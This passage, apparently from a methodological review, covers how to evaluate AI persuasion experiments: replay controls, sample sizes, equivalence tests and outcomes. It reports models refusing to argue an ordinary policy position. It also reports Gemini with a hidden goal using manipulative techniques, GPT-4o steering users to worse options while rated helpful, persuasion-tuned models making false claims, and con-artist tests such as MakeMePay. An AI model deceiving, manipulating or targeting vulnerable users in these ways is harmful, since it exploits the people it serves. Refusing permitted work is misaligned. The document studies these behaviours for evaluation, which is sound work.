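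Researchers also have to test the interaction effect directly. Finding that personal data had a statistically significant effect in chats but not in letters isn't enough, because the two effects may not differ significantly from each other. In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people using the neutral chat chose sponsored books significantly more often than the 20% expected by chance, while people using the search page did not. Yet the difference between the chat and the search page was only 4.4 percentage points (P = 0.59).

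### Replaying somebody else's conversation

A comparison between the leaflet and the chat without a profile doesn't show why a chat works better. The chat contains more material, presents it as a dialogue and answers what the person says. A replay condition can help separate these differences. Ruth reads a chat that another participant had with the chatbot, one turn at a time and at the original speed, instead of having her own.

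Every replay contains the same words as a live chat, so the two groups get identical material without any limit on what the chatbot writes. Suppose the replays move people by 5 points. Then 1 point of the chat's 2-point advantage over the leaflet would come from the longer text and its dialogue form, and the other would come from taking part, which includes both writing messages and getting replies. To separate the effects of writing and getting replies, researchers could ask some readers to type their thoughts after each turn without getting an answer.

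A replay also shows Ruth the other participant's messages, which could affect the result. Seeing another voter raise doubts and then change their mind might persuade her, while reading about concerns very different from her own might bore her. Showing only the chatbot's messages would avoid this but make many of them hard to follow.

No published experiment on AI persuasion appears to have used a replay. In the closest experiment, *Scaling up Interactive Argumentation by Providing Counterarguments with a Chatbot* (2022), Altay, Schwartz and colleagues gave people arguments against common objections to genetically modified food. Some people saw all the arguments at once, and others used a chatbot to select the ones most relevant to them. Attitudes became much more favourable in both groups, with no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. But the chatbot offered prepared arguments, so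 the experiment didn't test one that writes a new reply to each message.

*Interpersonal sensemaking and cooperation in investigative interviews* used a similar method. Participants went through an interview round by round, but the researchers had fixed the participants' responses in advance. This let the researchers create exchanges in which the two sides' motivations either always matched or never did. In pilot studies, people had kept switching between motivations, which would have made the comparison less clear. A replay also gives up a natural exchange in order to control its content.

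### What to hold equal

Every group should have the same model, issues and persuasive goal. If the letter's instructions say "persuade the reader" and the chatbot's say "help the user", the difference between their effects may come from the instructions. People in every group should also be equally aware that they are dealing with an AI. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared prepared paragraphs with live chats on Telegram. The researchers told everyone beforehand whether their partner was a human or a bot, which kept people from discovering the bot halfway through and losing interest.

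Holding length equal is harder, because models follow word limits only loosely. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed down the AI in the expert study, they changed each model's word target every day to correct for its earlier messages:

$$\text{next target} = \frac{E - p\bar{M}}{1 - p}$$

*E* is the average length they wanted, *M̄* is the average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned sample they had already collected. If they wanted 51 words and the model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, the next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If the model averaged 45 words for the rest of the sample, its overall average would be 51.

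Researchers can also hold time equal. In *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement*, pairs who each made a single statement took about seven minutes whether they spoke or wrote. The writers had longer to prepare and less time to take in each other's views. Both people prepared their statements before learning what the other thought, which removed most of the interaction. Researchers could similarly give people as long to read and think about a leaflet as others spend chatting.

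But making everything equal can remove part of the effect the experiment is supposed to measure, because answers to people's questions may bring in new claims. In the expert study, limits on length and speed cut the AI's effect by 4.2 points. Those points were a real part of the effect, since someone using an ordinary chatbot would use it without those limits.

An evaluation therefore needs an unrestricted chat to measure how much a leaflet test would underestimate the product. It also needs a chat matched to the leaflet in words, claims and time, to test whether the back-and-forth itself adds anything. If the unrestricted chat moved people by 6 points and the leaflet and matched chat each moved them by 4, the 2-point advantage would come entirely from the extra material and time.

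Letting the chats vary in length and then adjusting the results for it wouldn't solve the problem, because people who find the arguments convincing may keep talking. Comparing long chats with short ones would then partly compare people who were easy to persuade with people who weren't.

### Checking that the model used the data

Before concluding that personal data adds nothing, researchers should check that the model received it and used it. First, they should confirm that the profile reaches the model only in the groups meant to have one, and that nothing else differs between the groups. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested warning labels on a persuasive chatbot. The server never received data on which label a person had seen, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to it.

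They also checked for refusals. In a trial run, GPT-5.6 Terra refused in five of ten attempts to argue for a flat income tax, one of their 60 policies, so they reworded that policy. Refusals could also distort a test of whether personal data makes a model more persuasive. If a model refused more often when told to use someone's profile to persuade them, the data would look less useful than it was.

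Another check uses judges who don't know which group a message came from. They read the chatbot's opening message and two profiles, and guess which person it was sent to. If they are right only half the time, the profile probably didn't affect the message. Later messages are less useful because even a chatbot without a profile will respond to what the person has revealed.

Argyle and colleagues compared the texts themselves by converting each one into 1,024 numbers representing its meaning and plotting texts with similar meanings close together. The texts from each of the four approaches formed a separate cluster. They then had GPT-4o summarise each text's main argument in a sentence, and the clusters of summaries overlapped. The approaches therefore made much the same case but presented it differently.

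That result suited their purpose, but it would be ambiguous in a test of personal data. The profile might be useful because it leads the model to a different argument, as when the campaign's letter to Ruth opened with asthma. If every personalised text makes the same argument as the generic one, the experiment may have tested only a change of style.

### Trying hard enough

Adding a list of demographic facts to a prompt is a weak attempt at personalisation, so finding no gain from it doesn't set an upper limit on how much more persuasive a model could be if it used those facts better.

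In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the reward model chose among drafts that all used the same persuasion strategy within a conversation. The experiments therefore didn't test using the model to pick a story for one person and statistics for another. The researchers note that choosing across strategies would probably have worked better.

A stronger evaluation would try several methods of increasing difficulty:

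- putting the profile in the prompt
- having the model work out which of a dozen arguments best suits the person before it starts
- training a model on how earlier participants with similar profiles responded.

The experiment would then take the method that worked best in a pilot and test it on new people. The best of several pilot results is usually partly due to luck, so the method's pilot score is likely to be too high.

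In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, given the AI model, instructions, training and use of personal data. They predicted each conversation's effect from other conversations, so that none was chosen because it happened to go well. Those 500 moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition. This doesn't isolate the effect of personal data, but it shows how much a test of typical settings can underestimate a determined attempt to persuade.

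### People who drop out

Some people leave after the software has assigned them to a group, and those who remain may no longer be comparable across groups. If people who dislike the chatbot's arguments abandon the chat, while those who dislike a leaflet skim it and stay in the study, the chat will look more persuasive than it was.

Researchers should therefore record where people leave, starting from the last page that every group saw. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's labelling experiment, 6.3% of people without a label left after that point, compared with about 8% in each of the two groups with labels. This difference could easily be due to chance.

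In two of the experiments in the expert study, dropout differed between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the results with Lee bounds, a method that considers the worst cases. If 97% of letter readers and 94% of chat users finish, for example, researchers make the groups comparable by removing about 3% of the letter readers who finished. They calculate the difference twice, once without the readers with the highest ratings and once without those with the lowest. The true difference should lie between the two results, as long as the format doesn't make some people more likely to leave and others less likely.

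The AI's advantage over humans held up in this check, but a smaller effect might not. If the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, removing 3% from one end moves the average by about 1.4 points. That shift would not erase a 4-point advantage, but it could erase a gain of 0.43. For an effect that small, even a one-percentage-point gap in dropout is a problem.

### Fixing the plan in advance

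Adding a replay condition brings the number of groups to eight, which makes 28 possible pairs. Even if no version had any effect, one or two pairs would probably differ significantly by chance. Researchers can guard against picking these out afterwards by preregistering the study, which means publishing the plan before seeing the results. The plan should name the few comparisons that matter, the method of personalisation, the sample size and the rules for excluding people.

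Preregistration lets readers see when researchers depart from their original plan. In their eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues registered their analyses after assigning people to groups but before collecting any outcomes. They later listed six departures from the plan. One was that, partway through, they had started giving every group a lead story in the platform's daily digest and suggested conversation starters.

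### How many people the experiment needs

Smaller effects take more people to distinguish from chance. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of finding an effect of a given size if it exists, with a 5% threshold for statistical significance. To reach this, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary if researchers repeated the experiment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses this rule to calculate the smallest effect that its tests could reliably detect.

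For a comparison of two groups with *n* people each, the standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, where *σ* is the standard deviation of people's final ratings after allowing for their initial ones. The number of people needed in each group to detect a difference *d* is then

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

The interaction effect combines four averages, each with its own error. This increases the standard error to $\sigma\sqrt{4/n}$ and doubles the number needed in each group:

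$$n = 4\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

The table assumes a standard deviation of 20 points. The first two rows use effects from the British experiments.

| What researchers want to detect | Size in points | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a chat over a fixed message | 2.94 | about 730 | about 1,450 |
| Gain from personal data in a chat | 0.43 | about 33,900 | about 67,800 |
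| Interaction effect | 1 | about 12,500 | about 50,000 |
| Interaction effect | 0.43 | about 67,800 | about 271,000 |

An experiment can therefore be large enough to show that chats persuade more than leaflets but still far too small to usefully measure the effect of personal data. Paying 50,000 participants £12 an hour for 15 minutes each would cost £150,000 before platform fees. That covers only the four groups needed to estimate the interaction effect, and the mismatched, replay and control groups would cost extra.

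The assumed standard deviation is reasonable. The margin of error in the labelling experiment implies a standard deviation of about 19.5 points. The British results imply about 16, which would reduce every number in the table by 36%. Detecting a one-point interaction effect would then take about 8,000 people per group.

Many studies are much smaller. *Tailored Truths* (2025) reports an experiment in which 33 people spent an average of 105 minutes trying six kinds of interaction, including a generic debate, a personalised one and a fixed argument. With a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment with separate groups of 33 could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. Having each person try all six helps, but probably not enough to detect a gain of one or two points. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people read fixed statements or debated with a generic or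 a personalised AI. If the groups were of equal size, that experiment could reliably detect differences of about 8 points or more.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that personal data has no effect, since the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether any effect is negligible.

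Researchers first decide on the smallest effect that would matter, say 1 point in either direction. They then test whether the true effect is below +1 and whether it is above −1. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the effect is practically equivalent to zero. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −1 and +1.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used this method to test whether telling people they were talking with an AI made its arguments less persuasive. Before the experiment, they set the limits at 3.7 points in either direction. The label changed the chatbot's effect by an estimated 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. They could therefore rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points, but not one of 1 point.

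Narrower limits need many more people. If personal data had no effect on a chat, about 6,900 people per group would give an 80% chance of showing that any effect was smaller than 1 point. Doing the same for the interaction effect would take about 13,700 per group. An evaluator who only needs to rule out an increase in persuasiveness can run one of the two tests, which takes about 4,900 people per group for a simple comparison of two chats.

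Researchers have to base the limits on a judgment about what matters, not on the results, or they could widen them until the test succeeds. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls limits calculated from the data "exclusion bounds", because they show which effects a study can rule out but not whether the remaining ones are negligible. In the British experiments, for example, the 90% interval for the average gain from personal data runs from about 0.25 to 0.61 points, so the gain was statistically significant and clearly smaller than 1 point. Whether that makes it negligible depends on the use. Half a point might decide a very close referendum but would hardly matter for most purposes.

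### When every AI message is personalised

A study can use personal data in hundreds of messages without showing what effect the data had. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to add judges to the Supreme Court. One group read neutral texts, and the other four read arguments written by GPT-4 or by a small open model at one of three stages of training.

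All the AI's arguments were personalised. The models received each person's age, gender, education, ethnicity, employment and politics, along with a description of a value important to that person. The neutral texts used no personal data.

| Group | Personalised | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | No | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | Yes | 0.103 |
| The same model, also trained on persuasive arguments | Yes | 0.178 |
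| The same model, also trained to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments | Yes | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.055 |

The design works for its main purpose, comparing stages of training. Training on persuasive arguments significantly increased the small model's effect, and the last stage added no detectable gain. Dalmiere and colleagues rightly note that they would need an equivalence test to conclude that the last stage had no benefit.

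The results can't show what personal data contributed, because the GPT-4 group differed from the neutral group in two ways. It read arguments instead of neutral information, and those arguments were personalised. The difference between the groups is almost exactly zero, but that is only the sum of two unknown effects:

$$\text{GPT-4} - \text{neutral} = \text{effect of generic arguments} + \text{effect of personal data}$$

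Both effects could be zero, or GPT-4's generic arguments might have moved people by 0.05 and clumsy personalisation might have cancelled the gain. The small model's improvement is ambiguous in the same way, because training on persuasive arguments might have taught it to argue better in general or to make better use of the profiles.

Dalmiere and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce the large gain from personalisation in the GPT-4 debates. But their experiment couldn't have contradicted the gain, because nobody read GPT-4's arguments without personalisation. They also used the 81% figure from those debates to calculate how many participants they needed, although it doesn't measure the effect of personal data or of a stage of training.

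Two more groups would have solved the main problem. One would have read arguments that GPT-4 wrote with the same instructions but no profile, and the other would have read arguments based on somebody else's profile. But with about 164 people in each, as in the GPT-4 group, the study could have reliably detected only fairly large effects, of about 0.3 standard deviations or more.

The conspiracy experiment mentioned earlier has the same problem. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) gave the AI each person's own explanation of their belief as the opening message of the chat, while the control group talked with an AI about something unrelated.

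### Which groups earlier studies included

No study in the table has all four groups needed to estimate the interaction effect (F0, FP, C0 and CP), and none tested a chatbot that used another person's data.

| Study | F0 | FP | FM | C0 | CP | CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British experiments | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Argyle and colleagues | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| *Beyond One-Way Influence* | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
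| *Tailored Truths* | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* | ✓ | | | ✓ | | |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Caffier and colleagues | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Sehgal and colleagues | | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* | | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Costello and colleagues | | | | | ✓ | |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | | ✓ | | | | |

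## Which outcomes to measure

The result of comparing two ways of persuading people can depend on what researchers measure. In two large UK experiments, the chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign a petition. Yet most of the comparisons described so far measured only what people said they thought or intended, usually within minutes of the persuasion.

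### Signing a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Each person talked for about seven minutes with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. The model either tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs, or, in the control group, chatted about a neutral topic. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

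Conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, it also raised the average donation to the organisation by 8 pence.

The first experiment tested 15 versions of the chatbot, combining five models with three kinds of instruction. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petitions and the effect on signatures was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero, so there was no clear evidence that a chatbot's effect on opinions predicts its effect on action.

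Telling models to provide facts about the issue made them better at changing opinions but not at winning signatures. In the first experiment, this instruction raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the two raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

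Opinions changed most among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. If Ruth already favoured the road charge, a chat might barely change her rating of it but still get her to sign a petition for it, which an experiment that measured only opinions would miss.

The correlations are imprecise because they cover only 15 and eight versions of the chatbot. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The correlations also compare versions, not individuals, so they don't rule out that people who changed their minds were more likely to sign. The finding about facts is firmer because it comes from comparing large, randomly assigned groups and appeared in both experiments.

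Older research on fixed messages suggests the opposite. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, examined 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The versions that did better on attitudes generally also did better on intentions and behaviour, and intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. If both findings are right, opinions might predict action well for leaflets but poorly for chats, which would itself be a reason to evaluate chats separately. The petition experiments can't confirm this, because they included no fixed messages.

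Hackenburg and colleagues warn that comparing messages only by their effect on attitudes, such as personalised against generic ones, may be misleading about behaviour. They didn't test personalisation, so this is an inference from their general result. Two studies described earlier give it some support. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, mentioning people's backgrounds affected their confidence in the experts but had no detectable effect on their budget decisions. In the second charity experiment by Caffier and colleagues, readers rated the AI's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones, although tailored posts by humans and AI together raised more money. The gain of 0.43 points from personal data in the earlier British experiments is therefore weak evidence of whether such data would get more people to sign, donate or buy.

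Measuring actions also takes more participants, because a person either signs or doesn't. If about half of people sign, the standard deviation is 50 points, compared with the 20 assumed earlier for opinion ratings. Reliably detecting a three-point gain from personal data would take about 4,400 people per group for signatures and about 700 for ratings.

### Beliefs and money in Google DeepMind's experiments

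The manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both beliefs and actions. It involved 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India, and covered three subjects:

- **Public policy.** People considered a proposal such as replacing India's farm subsidies. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.
- **Finance.** People divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then invest a small real bonus in the plan they had chosen.
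- **Health.** People chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks. They could then give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, as participants learned at the end.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. Two groups talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as promoting a risky fund. For one group, the researchers told Gemini to use specific manipulative techniques. For the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent information. The third group turned over fixed cards that also favoured one side.

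People counted as having strengthened a belief if they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. Someone who started at 60 out of 100, for example, had to reach at least 80. People counted as having switched sides if they crossed the midpoint. The table gives the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the study's raw counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate |
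|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

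Gemini clearly changed beliefs about policy and finance more than the cards did, but finance was the only subject where it clearly affected what people did with their money. People in the finance task invested in their own final plan, so that result may partly reflect how confident they felt about it. The study also measured whether people would make a commitment that cost nothing. Gemini got more people to sign the policy petition than the cards did, but didn't clearly get more to ask for financial or health advice.

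In health, the version of Gemini given only a goal strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did (50% compared with 58%, P = 0.04 after correction for multiple comparisons). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made it less engaging. People rated this version's knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy.

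The cards were also unusually persuasive in health, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. When given only a goal, Gemini strengthened the beliefs of more people in health (50%) than in finance (42%). But the finance cards did so for only 17%, so Gemini's odds ratio relative to the cards was 3.53 in finance and 0.73 in health. A company could make the same chatbot look safe or dangerous by choosing more or less persuasive cards.

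The chat also differed from the cards in being interactive, in using Gemini's own arguments instead of the prepared ones, and in giving Gemini instructions to pursue a goal. The experiments therefore can't show how much conversation itself added. To isolate that, researchers would need to have Gemini write the cards under the same instructions and to include a control group that saw no persuasion.

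A single outcome would have hidden differences between the three countries. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely than others to commit to an action but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. These comparisons combined the Gemini groups with the card group, so they show that people in the three countries responded differently to persuasion in general, but not that Gemini's advantage over the cards varied by country.

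In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind describes the method as a validated way to measure manipulation in the real world, but adds that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. The caveat is the better guide, because someone who stakes a $1 bonus on a fund might not risk their savings on it.

### Attempts to manipulate and their success

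Akbulut and colleagues also measured propensity, or how often Gemini tried to manipulate people. Another language model checked Gemini's replies about public policy for eight techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attacks on an out-group, and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions or the information around them. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal.

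In the public policy conversations, the version of Gemini told to manipulate used manipulative techniques more than three times as often as the other version, but the two didn't differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Telling Gemini to manipulate did strengthen more beliefs in finance and make more people switch sides in health, but the researchers didn't count techniques in those conversations.

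People were less likely to change their beliefs or act when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Gemini may have appealed to fear and guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, so the first result doesn't show that these appeals backfire.

The counts are rough. The model that searched for the techniques was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. Human judges also disagreed about many of these.

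A chatbot can therefore score high on propensity and low on efficacy, or the reverse. It may constantly try to frighten people but rarely change their minds, or it may use none of the eight techniques and still change many minds with good arguments or plausible false statements. An evaluator needs to measure both, since manipulation can wrong people even when it fails.

Users' opinions of a chatbot are a poor measure of its effect on them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o gave advice while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated GPT-4o as helpful. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people noticed few manipulative turns in a conversation, though a warning at the right moment made them comply less. When one option is clearly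 better for the person, researchers can measure harm directly by counting how many people choose the worse one.

### How long the effect lasts

In the first of the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. Velez and colleagues found somewhat slower fading in a side experiment in which people discussed social media with a chatbot. The chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations when it took a positive view instead of a balanced one, and 60% of that shift remained three weeks later.

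In the expert study, which has the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. An effect that lasts this long is unlikely to come only from people giving the answer they think researchers want, which is one reason to include a follow-up even when durability isn't the main question.

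These results cover only conversations, so they don't show whether conversations have longer-lasting effects than fixed messages. Suppose the road-charge leaflet moves voters by 4 points and the chat by 6, making the chat 1.5 times as persuasive. If 25% of the leaflet's effect and 40% of the chat's remain a month later, the chat is then 2.4 times as persuasive (2.4 points against 1). If the chat's effect faded faster than the leaflet's, an immediate test would overstate the chat's relative advantage a month later.

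The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test that followed up on both conversations and fixed messages. OpenAI had more than 3,800 Americans listen to a GPT-4o audio clip or have a spoken conversation with the model, and measured which party they would prefer in a hypothetical vote. A week later, the effect was 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips, so almost nothing remained of either. The model is now more than two years old, and party preference may be harder to change than views on a single policy.

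Nobody yet knows whether an argument chosen to fit a particular person changes their beliefs for longer than a generic one. Costello and colleagues found lasting effects on conspiracy beliefs, but all their persuasive conversations were personalised, so they could not compare them with generic ones. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which tested manipulative conversations with 1,035 people, measured beliefs only immediately afterwards and leaves durability to later research.

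How much durability matters depends on the outcome. A change of opinion that fades within a month may not affect a vote six months later, but a signature or a payment stands even if the person later changes their mind. In the expert study's fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found no remaining effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later, but the charity still had the money from the first decision.

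### Whether the claims are true

Two chatbots can change opinions equally even if one uses accurate facts and the other uses false ones. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web access to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. It rated 81% as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

Methods that made the models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions predicted to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them (about seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, and 16% of them (about one) were inaccurate.

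The false claims were probably a by-product of the models making so many claims, not the reason the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This suggests that a model could be more truthful without being much less persuasive.

We can't rely on people to notice false claims. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot as true claims were.

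Accuracy is much easier to check for a fixed message, because a fact-checker can read the road-charge leaflet once and know what every household received. The chatbot may tell Ruth something false about night buses that it tells nobody else, so evaluators have to check a large sample of conversations. They should also compare the chatbot's accuracy with and without access to personal data, since a chatbot that knows about her son's asthma might exaggerate the danger to him.

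### Effects on a minority

Average effects can hide large differences between people. In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points overall, but 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points.

Splitting people by age, politics or education may not reveal those most at risk. In the expert study, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of 49 such groups, and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points in those 45. Gullibility, loneliness or debt may matter more. The chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues, for example, learned to single out the few simulated users who rewarded harmful advice.

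In the earlier example, personal data makes a chatbot 20 points more persuasive, but only for 2% of people. If researchers know who is in that 2%, for instance because they asked about gambling problems beforehand, they can compare those people directly. In a four-group experiment with 50,000 people, each group would include about 250 of them, enough to reliably detect an effect of 5 points. With 4,000 people, each group would include only 20, and the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 18 points or more.

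If researchers don't know whom to look for, the effect is very hard to detect, because the average would rise by only 0.4 points and the standard deviation of people's ratings would go from 20 to about 20.2. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance which kinds of vulnerability matter, measure them before the conversation and recruit extra people who have them. The experiment shouldn't expose vulnerable people to the harm being studied, and using a harmless topic or an invented product would reduce that risk.

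### A minimum set of outcomes

Researchers who compare fixed messages with conversations, or either one with and without personal data, should measure at least six things in every group:

1. **Opinion on a 0 to 100 scale, before and after.** This allows comparison with most earlier experiments. Researchers should report both the average change and the share of people who cross the midpoint. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which is about 12 points out of 100, but raised support in an imagined vote by 21 percentage points.
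2. **A real action that costs something.** Signing a petition, giving up part of a bonus or choosing between a better and a worse product can show effects that opinions miss. Where an action isn't possible, O'Keefe's results suggest that intentions are the best substitute.
3. **The same opinion at least a month later.** Otherwise, researchers can't tell a lasting change from a brief one, or learn whether one format fades faster than the other.
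4. **The number and share of false claims.** Participants rarely notice them, and the most persuasive version may also be the least accurate.
5. **How often the system uses manipulative techniques.** Success rates don't reveal this. Human experts should check a sample of the results, including difficult cases.
6. **Effects on people chosen in advance as likely to be vulnerable.** A small average gain can come from a large effect on a few people.

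Most of the extra cost comes from measuring a real action, following up with participants and recruiting vulnerable people. Researchers can measure accuracy and manipulative techniques from transcripts they already have, so there is little reason to leave these measures out of even a small study.

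## Testing with simulated users instead of people

A simulated user is a language model that plays the person being persuaded. Tests with simulated users take minutes instead of weeks, and they can show fairly reliably whether a model will try to persuade somebody. There is little evidence that they can measure how much more persuasive a model becomes when it has personal data. One problem is that a simulated user built from a profile may care about exactly what the profile lists.

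### Why developers want automated tests

The four-group experiment described earlier would need about 50,000 people and cost at least £150,000. By the time the results were ready, the developer might have replaced the model, and a new version can behave very differently from the last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that the willingness of Google's Gemini Pro models to argue for harmful acts rose and fell sharply between releases over about a year.

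Some tests would also be unethical with people. Nobody should measure how well a chatbot recruits for a terrorist group by letting it try.

In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen lists five methods from least to most expensive: checking whether a model refuses, running automated conversations with simulated users, having expert testers attack the model, monitoring real chat logs, and running randomised trials with people. The first two are the most common.

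### Scoring a single text

OpenAI's ChangeMyView test used posts from a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to change it. A model wrote a reply to each post, and human raters scored how persuasive the models' and forum users' replies were, from 1 to 5. In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reported that a random reply by GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini had roughly an 80–90% chance of scoring higher than a random human reply.

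The test was only partly automated, but nobody had to hold a conversation or change their mind. This is a reasonable way to compare fixed messages, as long as ratings reflect real effects. They don't always, as the ratings and donations in the second charity experiment by Caffier and colleagues showed.

ChangeMyView can't show much about personalisation, because the raters weren't the people who wrote the posts. A reply might suit the poster's situation and still fail to persuade a rater.

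A newer method replaces the raters with a model that predicts whether a reply will change a particular person's mind. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the same forum, where posters mark the replies that changed their view, so the outcomes come from real people. With Llama 3.3 70B as the predictor, adding a short profile based on the poster's earlier Reddit activity raised the F1 score from 33% to 47%. F1 combines the share of successful replies that the predictor finds with the share of its predicted successes that are correct.

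The gain looks much smaller on another measure. Given one successful and one unsuccessful reply, the predictor ranked the successful reply higher 65% of the time without a profile and 68% of the time with one. Guessing would score 50%. For GPT-4o mini, the figure fell from 64% without a profile to 63% with one.

Profiles limited to demographics led to worse predictions than those Park and colleagues had trained a model to write, and with GPT-4o mini they led to much worse predictions than no profile at all. The usefulness of a person's past posts was also almost uncorrelated across the three predictors, with rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.08. Noise in the scores for individual posts could explain some of this. But if a post reveals something that makes its author easier to persuade, it should usually improve predictions whichever predictor is used.

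### Persuading a simulated user

In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, the model under test plays a con artist. GPT-4o plays the target, who has just received $100 and is told to use it rationally. The test runs 1,000 conversations for each model.

A version of o3-mini without safety measures got a payment in 79% of conversations but collected only 9% of the money. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* reported that GPT-4.5 got paid more often than the other models in its comparison (57%), partly by asking for just two or three dollars. The company's deep research agent collected the largest share of the money (21%), so, as in the human experiments, the models' ranking depended on which outcome was measured.

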